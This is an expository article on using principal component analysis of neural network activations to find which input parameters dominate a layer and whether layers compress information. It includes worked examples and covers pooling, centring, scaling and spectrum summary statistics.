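# Principal component analysis of neural network layers: which input parameters dominate, and whether layers compress information

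## What principal component analysis does to a layer's activations

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a statistical method that finds the directions in which data points vary most. Statisticians use it to replace many correlated measurements with a few new ones that keep most of the variation. Neural network researchers apply it to activations, the numbers a network computes on the way from its input to its output. They run many inputs through a trained network, record one layer's activations for each, and find the directions in which those activations vary most.

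The analysis returns a set of directions and the amount of variation along each. Researchers read the leading directions as the quantities that the layer represents most strongly, such as the mass of a simulated object or the persona set up by a prompt. They compare the amounts of variation across layers to judge whether the network compresses its representation into fewer directions or spreads it over more.

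### From a layer to a matrix

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers and outputs another, called its activation vector. The network's design fixes the vector's length, d, which is the number of units in the layer. The vector gives the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space, so each input to the network corresponds to a point in that space. Blank (1997) explains in *Learning to See Analogies*, a dissertation on a network that completes analogies, that layers with more than three units require a special method because one can't plot their points and look for clusters.

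Transformers, the design behind most current language models, complicate the picture. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a separate vector for each, so a text of T tokens yields T vectors at every layer. Its layers also add to these vectors where older designs would replace them. The running total is the residual stream, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its update, leaving out normalisation, as

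h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output of layer ℓ + MLP output of layer ℓ

Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Expanding the equation gives the residual stream at layer ℓ as the sum of the initial embedding and the outputs of all layers up to ℓ. A direction that stands out at layer 20 may therefore have been added at layer 3 and carried along unchanged. Isolating a single layer's contribution requires recording that layer's own output rather than the stream.

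PCA needs one row of numbers per case. When a layer produces many vectors for one input, pooling combines them into a single vector, for example by averaging over the tokens. N inputs then give a matrix X with N rows and d columns for each layer. *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics* (2025) analyses a network that controls a simulated mouse limb, and instead treats every time step of every movement clip as a row of 512 numbers. The result then reflects changes within a clip as well as differences between clips.

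### Covariance, eigenvectors and explained variance

The calculation starts by subtracting the mean of the rows from each row. Greenacre, Groenen and colleagues (2023) call this centring mandatory in *Principal Component Analysis*. Each row of the centred matrix X* records how one input differs from the average input.

The covariance matrix S has d rows and d columns:

S = X*ᵀX* / (N − 1)

The diagonal of the covariance matrix holds the variance of each coordinate. Every other entry holds the covariance of two coordinates, which is positive if they tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.

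Now take any direction, written as a vector a of length 1. Multiplying a centred row by a, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up gives one number, the position of that input along the direction. Over all inputs the variance of these positions is aᵀSa. PCA looks for the a that makes it as large as possible. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive the answer with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which enforces the condition that a keeps length 1. They maximise aᵀSa − λ(aᵀa − 1), set the derivative to zero, and arrive at

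Sa = λa

A vector that satisfies this equation is an eigenvector of S. The matrix stretches it by a factor λ, its eigenvalue, without turning it. Multiplying both sides by aᵀ leaves the variance on the left and λ on the right, so the variance along an eigenvector equals its eigenvalue. The direction of greatest variance, called the first principal component (PC1), is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Each later component (PC2, PC3 and so on) has the greatest variance among all directions at right angles to the earlier ones.

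An input's position along a component is its score. The d numbers that make up the component are its loadings, and they show how much each coordinate contributes. Jolliffe and Cadima use "principal component" for the column of scores and find the other usage confusing, but neural network researchers commonly use it for the eigenvector. A component's sign is arbitrary because flipping the signs of all its loadings flips the signs of all its scores and changes nothing else. "High on PC1" therefore has no meaning until someone has checked which direction is positive.

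The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, which is the sum of the diagonal of S. Dividing one eigenvalue by this sum gives the share of variance that its component "explains", a term that doesn't imply causation here.

Most software skips the covariance matrix S and applies the singular value decomposition directly to the centred matrix, giving X* = ULAᵀ. The columns of A are the eigenvectors of S, the product UL contains the scores, and the diagonal matrix L contains the singular values. Squaring a singular value and dividing by N − 1 gives the matching eigenvalue. Greenacre and colleagues describe this as the more efficient way to get the same result.

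### An example by hand

A hypothetical network processes simulated objects and has a layer with only two coordinates. The object's mass and speed vary across five inputs.

| Object | Activation | Minus the mean | PC1 score | PC2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heavy, fast | (11, 5) | (5, 0) | 4.47 | 2.24 |
| heavy, slow | (9, 9) | (3, 4) | 4.47 | −2.24 |
| light, fast | (3, 1) | (−3, −4) | −4.47 | 2.24 |
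| light, slow | (1, 5) | (−5, 0) | −4.47 | −2.24 |
| medium, medium | (6, 5) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The mean is (6, 5). The squares of the first centred coordinate add up to 68, those of the second to 32, and the products of the two to 24. Dividing by N − 1 = 4 gives the covariance matrix

S = [ 17  6 ; 6  8 ]

The eigenvalues solve (17 − λ)(8 − λ) − 6² = 0, which simplifies to λ² − 25λ + 100 = 0. The solutions are 20 and 5. They add up to 25, as do the diagonal entries 17 and 8. PC1 explains 20/25, or 80 percent, of the variance, and PC2 the other 20 percent.

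For λ = 20, the first row of Sa = λa is 17a₁ + 6a₂ = 20a₁, so a₁ is twice a₂. Scaled to length 1, PC1 is (0.894, 0.447). The same step for λ = 5 gives PC2 = (0.447, −0.894), which is perpendicular to PC1.

The heavy, slow object has a centred activation of (3, 4). Projecting this onto the two components gives a PC1 score of 3 × 0.894 + 4 × 0.447 = 4.47 and a PC2 score of 3 × 0.447 − 4 × 0.894 = −2.24. Keeping only PC1 would replace the object's original activation, (9, 9), with the nearest point on the PC1 line, (10, 7), which is 2.24 away.

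The score columns show why the method appeals to people who study networks. PC1 separates heavy objects from light ones regardless of speed, and PC2 separates fast from slow regardless of weight. Neither original coordinate does this. The second, for example, is 5 for both the heavy, fast object and the light, slow one. The separation is perfect in this example, but it rarely is in real activations.

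### Origins and early use on hidden layers

The method dates back to Pearson (1901), who described in *On lines and planes of closest fit to systems of points* how to fit a line to points when every variable contains error. He minimised the squared perpendicular distances from the points to the line. The resulting line runs through the mean in the direction of PC1. By Pythagoras, a point's squared distance from the mean is its squared position along the line plus its squared distance from the line. The distances from the mean are fixed, so minimising the squared distances from the line maximises the squared positions along it. Pearson's formula for the angle of the line agrees with the example above: tan 2θ = 2 × 6 / (17 − 8) = 4/3, which corresponds to a slope of one half. Hotelling (1933) named the method in *Analysis of a complex of statistical variables into principal components*, published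 in a journal of educational psychology.

In *Distributed representations, simple recurrent networks, and grammatical structure* (1991), Elman applied PCA to a network with 70 hidden units that read sentences and predicted each next word. He froze the weights, ran the training set through the network, saved the hidden patterns and computed the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix, a procedure that has hardly changed since. The second component marked whether the subject of the main clause was singular or plural. To show how the network handled relative clauses, he plotted components 1 and 11, so even a low-ranked component was useful. Blank later found that the first component alone separated two kinds of letter part in the hidden layer of his analogy network. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey, credits Elman with introducing methods that were still in use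 decades later.

### The two questions

Elman had already addressed both of the questions that researchers now use the method to study. One is which input parameters dominate a layer, meaning which differences among the inputs account for the largest differences in its activations. His finding about singular and plural subjects is an answer to this question.

PCA is also used to study whether layers compress information. Elman suggested that the eigenvalues could be used to estimate how many hidden units the task needed. Current work compares eigenvalues across layers, and the results differ sharply between networks. *Toward Better Geometric Representations for Molecule Generative Models* (2026) reports that the top five components explain 83.3 percent of the variance in the first layer of a molecular model and 45.0 percent in the last, and concludes that deeper layers encode molecular information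 across more dimensions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in the small language model Pythia-160M, the first component's share of the variance rises from 5 percent at the embedding to 93 percent at layer 4. The share is still 64 percent at the last layer, but drops to 6 percent after the final normalisation, which rescales the activations. In untrained copies of the model it stays between roughly 4 and 5 percent throughout, so training produces the concentration. Because rescaling removes most of this concentration, it may not reflect compression of information.

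Greenacre and colleagues use "information" to mean total variance when they describe what PCA combines. The mouse study measures the compression "achieved by PCA" by the variance that three components explain, which indicates how well a short summary fits the data. Neither quantity shows whether the network has discarded any details of its input.

### What "dominate" can refer to

An input parameter is a quantity that varies across the inputs, such as mass or speed in the example. In machine learning, "parameter" alone usually means a weight, a number that training adjusts. PCA of activations does not rank the weights. They affect the activations, but X does not contain them, and a large eigenvalue does not show which weights produced it.

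The loadings show how much each coordinate contributes to a principal component. If one loading of PC1 is close to 1 or −1 and the rest are close to 0, a single coordinate accounts for most of that axis. How meaningful this is depends on where the activations were recorded. Inside an MLP, Barez and colleagues explain, the nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, which gives individual coordinates a special role. The mathematics of the residual stream doesn't single out coordinates in this way, but some still stand out in trained transformers. Anthropic's *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each coordinate.

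Principal component analysis links a layer to input parameters only indirectly, through the scores. The matrix X has no column for mass, so the calculation above would have returned the same two axes if nobody had known which objects were heavy. The link to mass came from comparing the scores with the labels afterwards. "Mass dominates this layer" is therefore a claim about both an eigenvector and the match between its scores and the objects' masses.

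### What the method takes for granted

PCA describes a layer's activations with straight axes. Elman called this a shortcoming because later layers may combine the components nonlinearly. Straight axes also describe curved arrangements poorly. For example, if a layer places compass headings around a circle, PCA returns two axes, neither of which represents the heading by itself.

The principal axes must also be perpendicular, but the directions along which a network encodes parameters need not be. Suppose two unrelated parameters contribute equally to the variance, along directions 60 degrees apart. PC1 then lies halfway between them, explains 75 percent of their combined variance and follows the sum of the two parameters. The problem is general if the superposition hypothesis holds. Barez and colleagues state it as the claim that a model encodes more features than its activations have dimensions.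 In that case the features cannot all be orthogonal, and d perpendicular axes cannot include one for each feature.

PCA ranks components by variance, so a quantity that barely changes the activations ranks low even if the network relies on it. In *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the variance matters for classification in ResNet-18, an image network. They projected each block's activations onto the leading components and trained simple classifiers on the result. In the later half of the network, components holding only 20 to 40 percent of the variance were enough for 90 percent of the best accuracy. In the earlier blocks, one of the classifiers, a support vector machine, kept improving as they added low-variance components. Most of the variance can therefore be unnecessary for a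 task, even when some low-variance components are useful.

Finally, the components depend on the chosen inputs as much as on the network. Jolliffe and Cadima stress that the dataset at hand defines them. If speed varies over three times the range in the two-coordinate example, and the layer responds in proportion, the variance along the speed direction grows ninefold, from 5 to 45, while the variance along the mass direction stays at 20. The speed direction then becomes PC1, with 69 percent of the total variance, even though the network's weights are unchanged.

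## Choosing inputs, pooling the activations and scaling them

Before running PCA, a researcher decides which inputs to use, where in the layer to record activations, how to combine each input's activation vectors into one row of X, and whether to rescale the result. Any of these decisions can change which direction is the first principal component.

### The input set

Many studies use ordinary text or photographs. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) ran language models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing section headings and passages under 30 tokens. *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* (Elmoznino and Bonner, 2024) used 10,000 photographs. Natural inputs show how a layer's activations vary across the kind of material it normally handles. They are less useful for finding which input parameter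 dominates, because topic, length, style and many other properties vary together and are mostly unlabelled.

Correlated input parameters distort the components. In the two-coordinate example, the variance was 20 along the mass direction and 5 along the speed direction, and the two were uncorrelated because heavy and light objects each came in a fast and a slow version. Suppose instead that heavier objects tend to be faster, as they might in a natural collection, with a correlation of 0.6. The covariance between the two directions is then 0.6 × √(20 × 5) = 6, and the eigenvalues become 22.1 and 2.9. PC1's share of the variance rises from 80 to 88 percent and its axis tilts 19 degrees from mass towards speed, even though the layer responds to each parameter exactly as before.

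The researcher can avoid this with a grid, picking a few levels of each parameter and generating every combination, so that each input has neighbours that differ from it in only one parameter. Varying one parameter at a time around a single baseline takes fewer inputs but misses effects that appear only when parameters change together. With either method, the ranking depends partly on the chosen ranges, as it did when the range of speed was tripled in the example. The ranges therefore need a justification from outside the network, such as the spread of each parameter in the training data.

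Changing only one thing in a text is hard. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) studied how the language model Gemma 3 4B represents contradictions and paradoxes. The 85 statements formed 17 families, each with an original, three rewordings and a coherent control on the same topic. For a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, the control was a square drawn inside a circle. Even so, as Lee points out, the controls were the only coherent statements. An axis that separates them from the other statements could therefore reflect some other habit in how the controls were worded.

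The type of text and the length of the passages also affect the spectrum. When Skean and colleagues replaced more and more of a prompt's tokens with repeats from the same prompt, the eigenvalues computed over its tokens became more concentrated in the middle layers of Pythia-410M. Replacing tokens with random ones made the eigenvalues less concentrated, mainly in the first few layers. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that at layer 6 of Pythia-160M, PC1 held 88 percent of the variance over single tokens with 128-token passages, and 67 percent with 512-token passages.

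### Where in the layer to record

Researchers can record activations in at least three places in most current transformers: the residual stream after a block, the output of the attention or MLP step before it joins the stream, and the stream after normalisation, which the next step receives as input. The residual stream contains everything available to later layers, not just one step's contribution.

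The choice of which activations to measure can determine whether a layer appears to compress information. Skean and colleagues measured how concentrated the eigenvalues were after every step inside the blocks. The eigenvalues were only mildly concentrated in the attention and MLP outputs, but markedly more so after these outputs were added to the residual stream, and they conclude that the residual connections filter information. However, because the stream is a running total, a single large vector from an early layer can also concentrate its eigenvalues at every later layer, even if those layers filter out nothing.

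Normalisation matters just as much, as the fall in PC1's share in Pythia-160M showed. It divides each token's vector by a measure of that vector's size and then usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, so it changes the vectors' lengths and the coordinates' relative scale. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) reports recording activations after the last block's MLP and before the final normalisation. Readers need this information to compare percentages between studies.

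### Ways of pooling

The simplest option is not to pool. *Transformers learn factored representations* treats every token as a row, so M texts of L tokens give M × L rows. This suits questions about individual tokens, but it mixes differences within texts with differences between them, much as the mouse study did with its clips.

Taking the last token's activations gives one row per input. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) explains why this works for models that generate text from left to right. Each position's state depends only on that position and the ones before it, so only the last state can reflect the whole input. Lee used the final token of the prompt, just before the model began its answer. If all prompts end with the same words, the last token is the same in every row, so the token itself can't cause differences between rows. Otherwise,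 the components may partly reflect how the texts end.

Mean pooling averages the vectors of all T tokens:

h̄ = (1/T) Σₜ hₜ

The average need not cover the whole text. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) mostly averages over only the tokens that the model generates, and researchers who study personas also average over the response. *PoolBench* (2026), a benchmark of 19 pooling methods, includes averages over only the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, over only the named entities, and over all tokens, weighted by the attention each receives.

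Averaging dilutes a signal that is present in only a few tokens. Max pooling, which takes the largest value of each coordinate across the tokens, preserves such signals but is more sensitive to outliers. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) compared these methods for detecting environmental, social and governance topics in text. The last token worked best for environmental topics, and max pooling worked best for social and governance topics. These results are about detecting a known concept, so they don't show which method is best for PCA, but they suggest that no single method suits every parameter.

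A convolutional image network has the same problem with positions instead of tokens, since each channel produces a map of values across the image. Elmoznino and Bonner averaged each map to measure how many image properties a layer encodes, rather than how those properties vary across space. They then repeated the analysis on flattened maps, which keep every position as a separate coordinate. Their main result, that layers that use more dimensions predict brain responses better, still held but was weaker.

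### What averaging does to the covariance

Averaging changes the ranking of the axes in a predictable way. Write the activation of token t in input i as

hᵢₜ = μ + bᵢ + wᵢₜ

where μ is the overall mean, bᵢ is the part that all tokens of input i share, and wᵢₜ is what is particular to the token. Let B be the covariance matrix of the shared parts and W that of the token-specific parts. Multiplying out (b + w)(b + w)ᵀ gives bbᵀ, wwᵀ and two cross terms. If b and w are uncorrelated, the cross terms average to zero, and the covariance over single tokens is

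S = B + W

B is the between-input part and W the within-input part.

Averaging the T tokens of an input leaves bᵢ as it is and replaces wᵢₜ with an average of T such terms. If these are independent, their sum has covariance TW. Dividing the sum by T divides its covariance by T², so the pooled vectors have covariance

S̄ = B + W/T

Suppose tokens within an input differ only along axis A, with variance 9, and inputs differ from one another only along axis B, with variance 1.

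| Rows of the matrix | Variance on A | Variance on B | Larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| single tokens | 9 | 1 | A, 90% |
| means of 100 independent tokens | 0.09 | 1 | B, 92% |
| means of 100 tokens in 10 runs of 10 identical vectors | 0.9 | 1 | B, 53% |

Averaging reduces variance less when the tokens are positively correlated. The variance of an average is the sum of the covariances of all T² pairs of tokens, divided by T². If the tokens are independent, only the T pairs of a token with itself contribute. Positively correlated neighbours add further terms. In the last row of the table, ten runs of identical vectors amount to ten independent values, so the variance on A falls by a factor of 10, not 100. Neighbouring words in real text share a topic and a sentence, so averaging usually reduces the variance by a factor smaller than T.

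*Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) derives a similar effect in a theory of image networks. Compared with flattening, average pooling divides most eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between inputs by roughly the number of positions. In one of the theory's regimes, pooling barely changes the largest eigenvalue.

Part of W comes from a token's position in the text. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) separates this part by averaging the activations at each position over many texts and subtracting the overall mean. If all inputs have the same length, the position effects average to the same vector for every input, and centring removes that vector. If the lengths differ, short and long inputs average over different positions, so length itself becomes an input parameter. The first token can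 make this worse, because in many language models it has extremely large values in a few coordinates, called massive activations. Its weight in an average over T tokens is 1/T, so it counts twice as much in a prompt of 50 tokens as in one of 100.

Researchers can also average over inputs. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) analyses a model that plays games over several rounds. It averages the model's activations by condition, because differences between individual games would hide how the activations change from round to round. The first four components explain about 64 percent of the variance in these averages under low reasoning effort and 61 percent under high. The percentages could be quite different for single games, which also contain the variation that averaging reduced.

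### One prompt or many

The distinction between B and W also separates two easily confused kinds of spectrum. Skean and colleagues summarise the eigenvalues by dividing each by their sum and computing the entropy of the resulting shares, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. The entropy is low if a few eigenvalues dominate and high if they are about equal.

They apply this formula to two matrices. For "prompt entropy", the rows are the tokens of a single prompt, so the result depends on how tokens differ within a text. For "dataset entropy", the matrix has one row per prompt, the mean over that prompt's tokens, so the result depends mainly on how texts differ from one another.

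Prompt entropy can be high while dataset entropy is low, and vice versa. If a layer gives every token of a prompt the same vector, but a different one for each prompt, prompt entropy is zero and dataset entropy can be high. If the tokens of every prompt spread out widely around the same average, prompt entropy is high and dataset entropy is zero. Skean and colleagues prove that high prompt entropy goes with higher dataset entropy, but they assume unit-length token vectors, normally distributed data and a model that treats all directions alike. Text and trained transformers don't satisfy these assumptions.

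The drop in entropy reported for the middle layers of models such as Pythia is a drop in prompt entropy, which means that the tokens within a text become more alike or line up along fewer directions. The layer may still preserve the differences between texts.

### Centring

PCA subtracts the mean from every row, but it is easy to leave this step out. Standard functions for the covariance matrix include it, while the singular value decomposition does not. Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, show what happens without it. With X* as the centred matrix and m as the mean vector,

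XᵀX = X*ᵀX* + N m mᵀ

The last term acts only along the direction of the mean, and it grows with the square of the mean's length. If the mean is long enough compared with the spread of the data, its direction becomes the first axis.

The five objects of the two-coordinate example have the mean (6, 5). Without centring, the matrix is

XᵀX = [ 248  174 ; 174  157 ]

and its eigenvalues are 382 and 23. The first axis appears to explain 94 percent, but it lies only 2 degrees from the direction of the mean and 11 degrees from the true PC1. The centred matrix X*ᵀX* has eigenvalues 80 and 20. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) proves that the two sets always interlock, with each centred eigenvalue no larger than the uncentred one of the same rank and no smaller than the next.

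One shortcut is to skip centring and ignore the first axis. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) shows that this matches centring exactly if the first uncentred axis points along the mean, and reports that the axis nearly does so in practice. The shortcut fails in the example because the remaining axis mostly follows speed, so ignoring the first axis removes most of the difference between heavy and light objects.

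Skean and colleagues compute entropy from the uncentred matrix, so adding the same large vector to every row lowers the entropy even though the differences between rows stay the same. Repeating the calculation with the mean removed is a useful check.

The analyst also chooses which mean to subtract. Subtracting each prompt's own mean from its tokens' activations removes variation between prompts and leaves only variation within them. Subtracting the mean activation at each position removes the average effect of position.

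### Standardising each coordinate

Standardising divides every centred coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates have variance 1. Suppose there are three coordinates. The first has variance 100 and is uncorrelated with the other two, which each have variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. The eigenvalues are 100, 1.8 and 0.2, and PC1 is the first coordinate, with 98 percent of the variance. After standardising, the eigenvalues are 1.8, 1 and 0.2. PC1 is then the direction in which the second and third coordinates rise together, with 60 percent of the variance, and the first coordinate is PC2, with 33 percent.

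The values 1.8 and 0.2 don't change because their axes are perpendicular to the only coordinate that the scaling affects. *A Scale Invariance Property of PCA* (2026) derives the general rule that stretching the data along one direction increases every non-zero eigenvalue whose axis isn't perpendicular to that direction and leaves the others unchanged.

Statisticians standardise when the columns have different units, such as kilograms and metres. The coordinates of a layer have no such units, so the case for standardising them is weaker. Standardising stops a few coordinates with very large variance from dominating the result, but it magnifies coordinates that hardly vary, which may contain mostly noise. It also makes the result depend on the choice of coordinates, because rotating the activation space leaves the eigenvalues of ordinary PCA unchanged but alters those of standardised data.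 This is a drawback for a residual stream whose coordinates have no special role in the mathematics. Lee centred the activations for PCA without standardising them.

Dividing a whole layer's activations by one number scales all of the layer's eigenvalues by the same factor, so their shares and order stay the same. *PRISM* (2026) does this to combine several layers in one analysis. Whitening, by contrast, rescales every principal component to the same variance, so the components can no longer be ranked by variance.

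### Scaling each vector to unit length

Unit-length scaling divides each row, the vector for one input, by its length, so that only its direction matters. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) scale the vectors this way before using PCA to sort images into broad classes, so that the classes don't depend on magnitude.

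The five objects show how much this can change. Their activations have the following lengths:

| Object | Activation | Length | Unit-length vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| heavy, fast | (11, 5) | 12.1 | (0.91, 0.41) |
| heavy, slow | (9, 9) | 12.7 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| light, fast | (3, 1) | 3.2 | (0.95, 0.32) |
| light, slow | (1, 5) | 5.1 | (0.20, 0.98) |
| medium, medium | (6, 5) | 7.8 | (0.77, 0.64) |

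Centring the unit-length vectors and repeating the PCA gives a PC1 that explains 97 percent of the variance and separates fast objects from slow ones. Mass explained 80 percent of the variance before the scaling. It no longer has its own principal component because the layer encodes it largely through vector length, which the scaling makes equal for all vectors.

The order of the steps matters. Scaling before centring, as here, removes each vector's distance from zero. Scaling after centring removes its distance from the average input, and would be impossible for the medium object, whose centred vector is zero. With mean pooling, it also matters whether scaling comes before or after averaging. Suppose one token has the vector (1000, 0) and 99 others have (0, 10). Their mean is (10, 9.9), so the first token counts for about as much as the other 99 combined, and scaling the mean doesn't correct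 this. Scaling each token before averaging would reduce the first token's weight to one in a hundred.

A researcher can check whether a dominant component mainly reflects vector length by correlating the PC1 scores with the lengths of the original vectors, then repeating the PCA on vectors scaled to unit length. Lee did this at layer 12 of Gemma 3 4B, where PC1 explained 92.2 percent of the variance before scaling. The correlation was 0.99995, and PC1's share fell to 26.1 percent after scaling. Lee concludes that the original plot mostly showed differences in length rather than between coherent and incoherent statements.

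A component can correlate strongly with length and still be meaningful. In the five-object example, PC1 follows mass perfectly and also has a correlation of 0.98 with length. We need the labels to distinguish this case from one in which length reflects nothing of interest.

For several concepts in language models, there is evidence that the length of an activation vector adds little information beyond its direction. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) trained linear classifiers on activations from Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Classifiers given unit-length vectors were almost as accurate as those given the original vectors, while those given only the length were close to chance. This held even in Gemma, where lengths vary much more than in the other two. Other parameters, such as the intensity of a stimulus, might still affect mainly the length,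 so it is safer to report the analysis both with and without scaling.

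## Measuring the spectrum and collecting enough samples

PCA of a layer with d units returns d eigenvalues, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_d. To compare layers, researchers usually reduce this variance spectrum to one or two numbers per layer. Two common statistics can differ more than fortyfold on the same spectrum. Analyzing too few inputs also makes a layer look more compressed than it is.

### Ways to summarise a spectrum

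Let pᵢ = λᵢ / (λ₁ + … + λ_d) be component i's share of the variance. The simplest statistic is p₁, the PC1 share. Another is the smallest k for which p₁ + … + p_k reaches a threshold, usually 90, 95 or 99 percent.

The threshold is a convention, and changing it can greatly change the count. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) uses a 98 percent threshold and notes that its count of 60 to 70 components depends on that choice. Some analysts instead look for an "elbow", a component with much more variance than the next one. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), a textbook, uses a set of handwritten digits to show that real spectra often have no clear elbow.

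The participation ratio avoids a threshold:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² = 1 / Σpᵢ²

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, each of the D shares is 1/D and the participation ratio is D. Adding one tiny eigenvalue would raise the matrix's rank by one but barely change the participation ratio, so Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) call the ratio a soft count in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*.

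Effective rank is another soft count, the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

ER = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Like the participation ratio, the entropy-based measure equals D when there are D equal eigenvalues, but it gives small eigenvalues more weight. A component with 0.001 of the variance adds only 0.000001 to the sum of squares in the participation ratio, but 0.0069 to the entropy. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses both statistics to measure how varied language models' outputs are, and notes that the two can disagree when many small eigenvalues together hold much of the variance.

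Effective rank and the participation ratio can grow at different rates in real networks. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, trained small language models with MLP hidden layers of different widths. Effective rank grew almost in proportion to width, with a power-law exponent between 0.87 and 1.07. The participation ratio grew more slowly, with an exponent between 0.41 and 0.60 and much more scatter. They conclude that widening a layer mostly adds directions with little variance. Using only one of these statistics would have given a misleading picture of how the models use the extra units.

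Matrix-based entropy starts from XXᵀ, the N × N matrix of inner products between the activation vectors. This matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as XᵀX, so if X is centred, the entropy of their shares is simply the logarithm of the effective rank. This doesn't hold for the uncentred version that Skean and colleagues use. The general definition has an adjustable order α:

S_α = log(Σ pᵢ^α) / (1 − α)

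As α approaches 1 this becomes the ordinary entropy, and at α = 2 it is the logarithm of the participation ratio.

The last common statistic describes the shape of the spectrum. If λₖ is proportional to k^(−α), where α is now the power-law exponent, a plot of log λₖ against log k is a straight line with slope −α. Liu, Paquette and Sous, in *Evolution of the Spectral Dimension of Transformer Activations*, report exponents below 1 that increase gradually from layer to layer. With exponents this low, the variance is spread across many components. For example, with an exponent of 0.5 and 1,000 components, PC1 holds 1.6 percent of the variance and the first hundred components hold 30 percent. The line may fit most of the spectrum even when the first eigenvalue lies far above it, so the exponent can't replace the PC1 share.

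### One spectrum, several answers

Suppose a layer has one eigenvalue of 90 and a hundred of 0.1 each, for a total of 100. The table gives each statistic for the spectrum with and without PC1.

| Statistic | Whole spectrum | Without PC1 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 share | 90% | 1% | how far one direction dominates |
| components for 90% | 1 | 90 | size of a linear summary that loses at most 10% of the variance |
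| components for 95% | 51 | 95 | the same, losing at most 5% |
| components for 99% | 91 | 99 | the same, losing at most 1% |
| participation ratio | 1.2 | 100 | number of directions that hold most of the variance |
| effective rank, from eigenvalues | 2.2 | 100 | number of directions in use, with more weight on small ones |
| effective rank, from singular values | 59 | 100 | the same, with far more weight on small ones |
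| matrix-based entropy, centred | 0.79 | 4.61 | logarithm of the eigenvalue-based effective rank |
| power-law exponent | 0.29 | 0 | how fast variance falls from one component to the next |

The participation ratio is 100² / (90² + 100 × 0.1²) = 10,000 / 8,101, or about 1.2. The entropy is −0.9 log 0.9 − 100 × 0.001 log 0.001 = 0.79, whose exponential is 2.2. The exponent of 0.29 comes from fitting a line through all 101 points and does not describe either the large first eigenvalue or the flat remainder.

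The table has two rows for effective rank because some papers compute the shares from eigenvalues and others from singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes the shares more equal, which raises the effective rank. For a spectrum with eigenvalue shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the eigenvalue version gives 1.38. The square roots are 0.949 and 0.316, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25 and give 1.75. If the 0.1 share is instead split equally among a hundred eigenvalues, the eigenvalue version gives 2.2 and the singular value version gives 59.

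Papers name these measures inconsistently. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) calls the participation ratio "effective rank", while Jha and Reagen call it "hard rank" and call the eigenvalue-based effective rank "soft rank". Values from two papers are comparable only if both use the same formula.

The column without PC1 matters most for claims about compression. Variance outside PC1 is spread as evenly as possible across the other hundred directions, but PC1 is so large that the participation ratio is only 1.2, which on its own would suggest that the layer had compressed everything into one direction. Reporting the statistics with and without PC1 distinguishes a narrow spectrum from a broad one with a single large outlier.

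### Why too few inputs shrink the count

N centred inputs produce at most N − 1 non-zero eigenvalues. With 40 inputs, PCA can therefore find at most 39 components, but the layer above needs 51 to explain 95 percent of the variance. The statistics become inaccurate well before the number of inputs is small enough for this limit to matter, because chance alignments between inputs make some directions look more important than they are.

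For the participation ratio, Chun and colleagues give a simple approximation. With P inputs and Q units (N and d in the earlier notation),

1/measured ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true

If the true value is 100, then 200 inputs and 768 units give 1 / (0.005 + 0.0013 + 0.01), or about 61.

The 1/P term comes from comparing each input with itself. Suppose that all the centred activation vectors have length r. The sum of the eigenvalues is then proportional to Pr², and the sum of their squares, with the same scaling, to the squared inner products of all P² pairs of inputs. Two different inputs have an average squared inner product of r⁴/true. An input paired with itself always gives r⁴, however many dimensions the layer uses. Therefore

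1/measured ≈ [P r⁴ + P(P − 1) r⁴/true] / (P r²)² ≈ 1/P + 1/true

The 1/Q term arises in the same way when the recorded units are a random sample of a larger population, such as a few hundred neurons from a brain region. In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit. If the "true" value means the participation ratio of the full layer over unlimited inputs, the 1/Q term drops out and the estimate in the example becomes 67.

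| Inputs | Measured, if the 768 units are a sample | Measured, if they are the whole layer |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 32 | 33 |
| 200 | 61 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 81 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 88 | 99 |

(True value 100 throughout.)

*Covariance Spectrum in Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) uses an equivalent formula without a term for sampled units, taken from earlier work by Hu and Sompolinsky.

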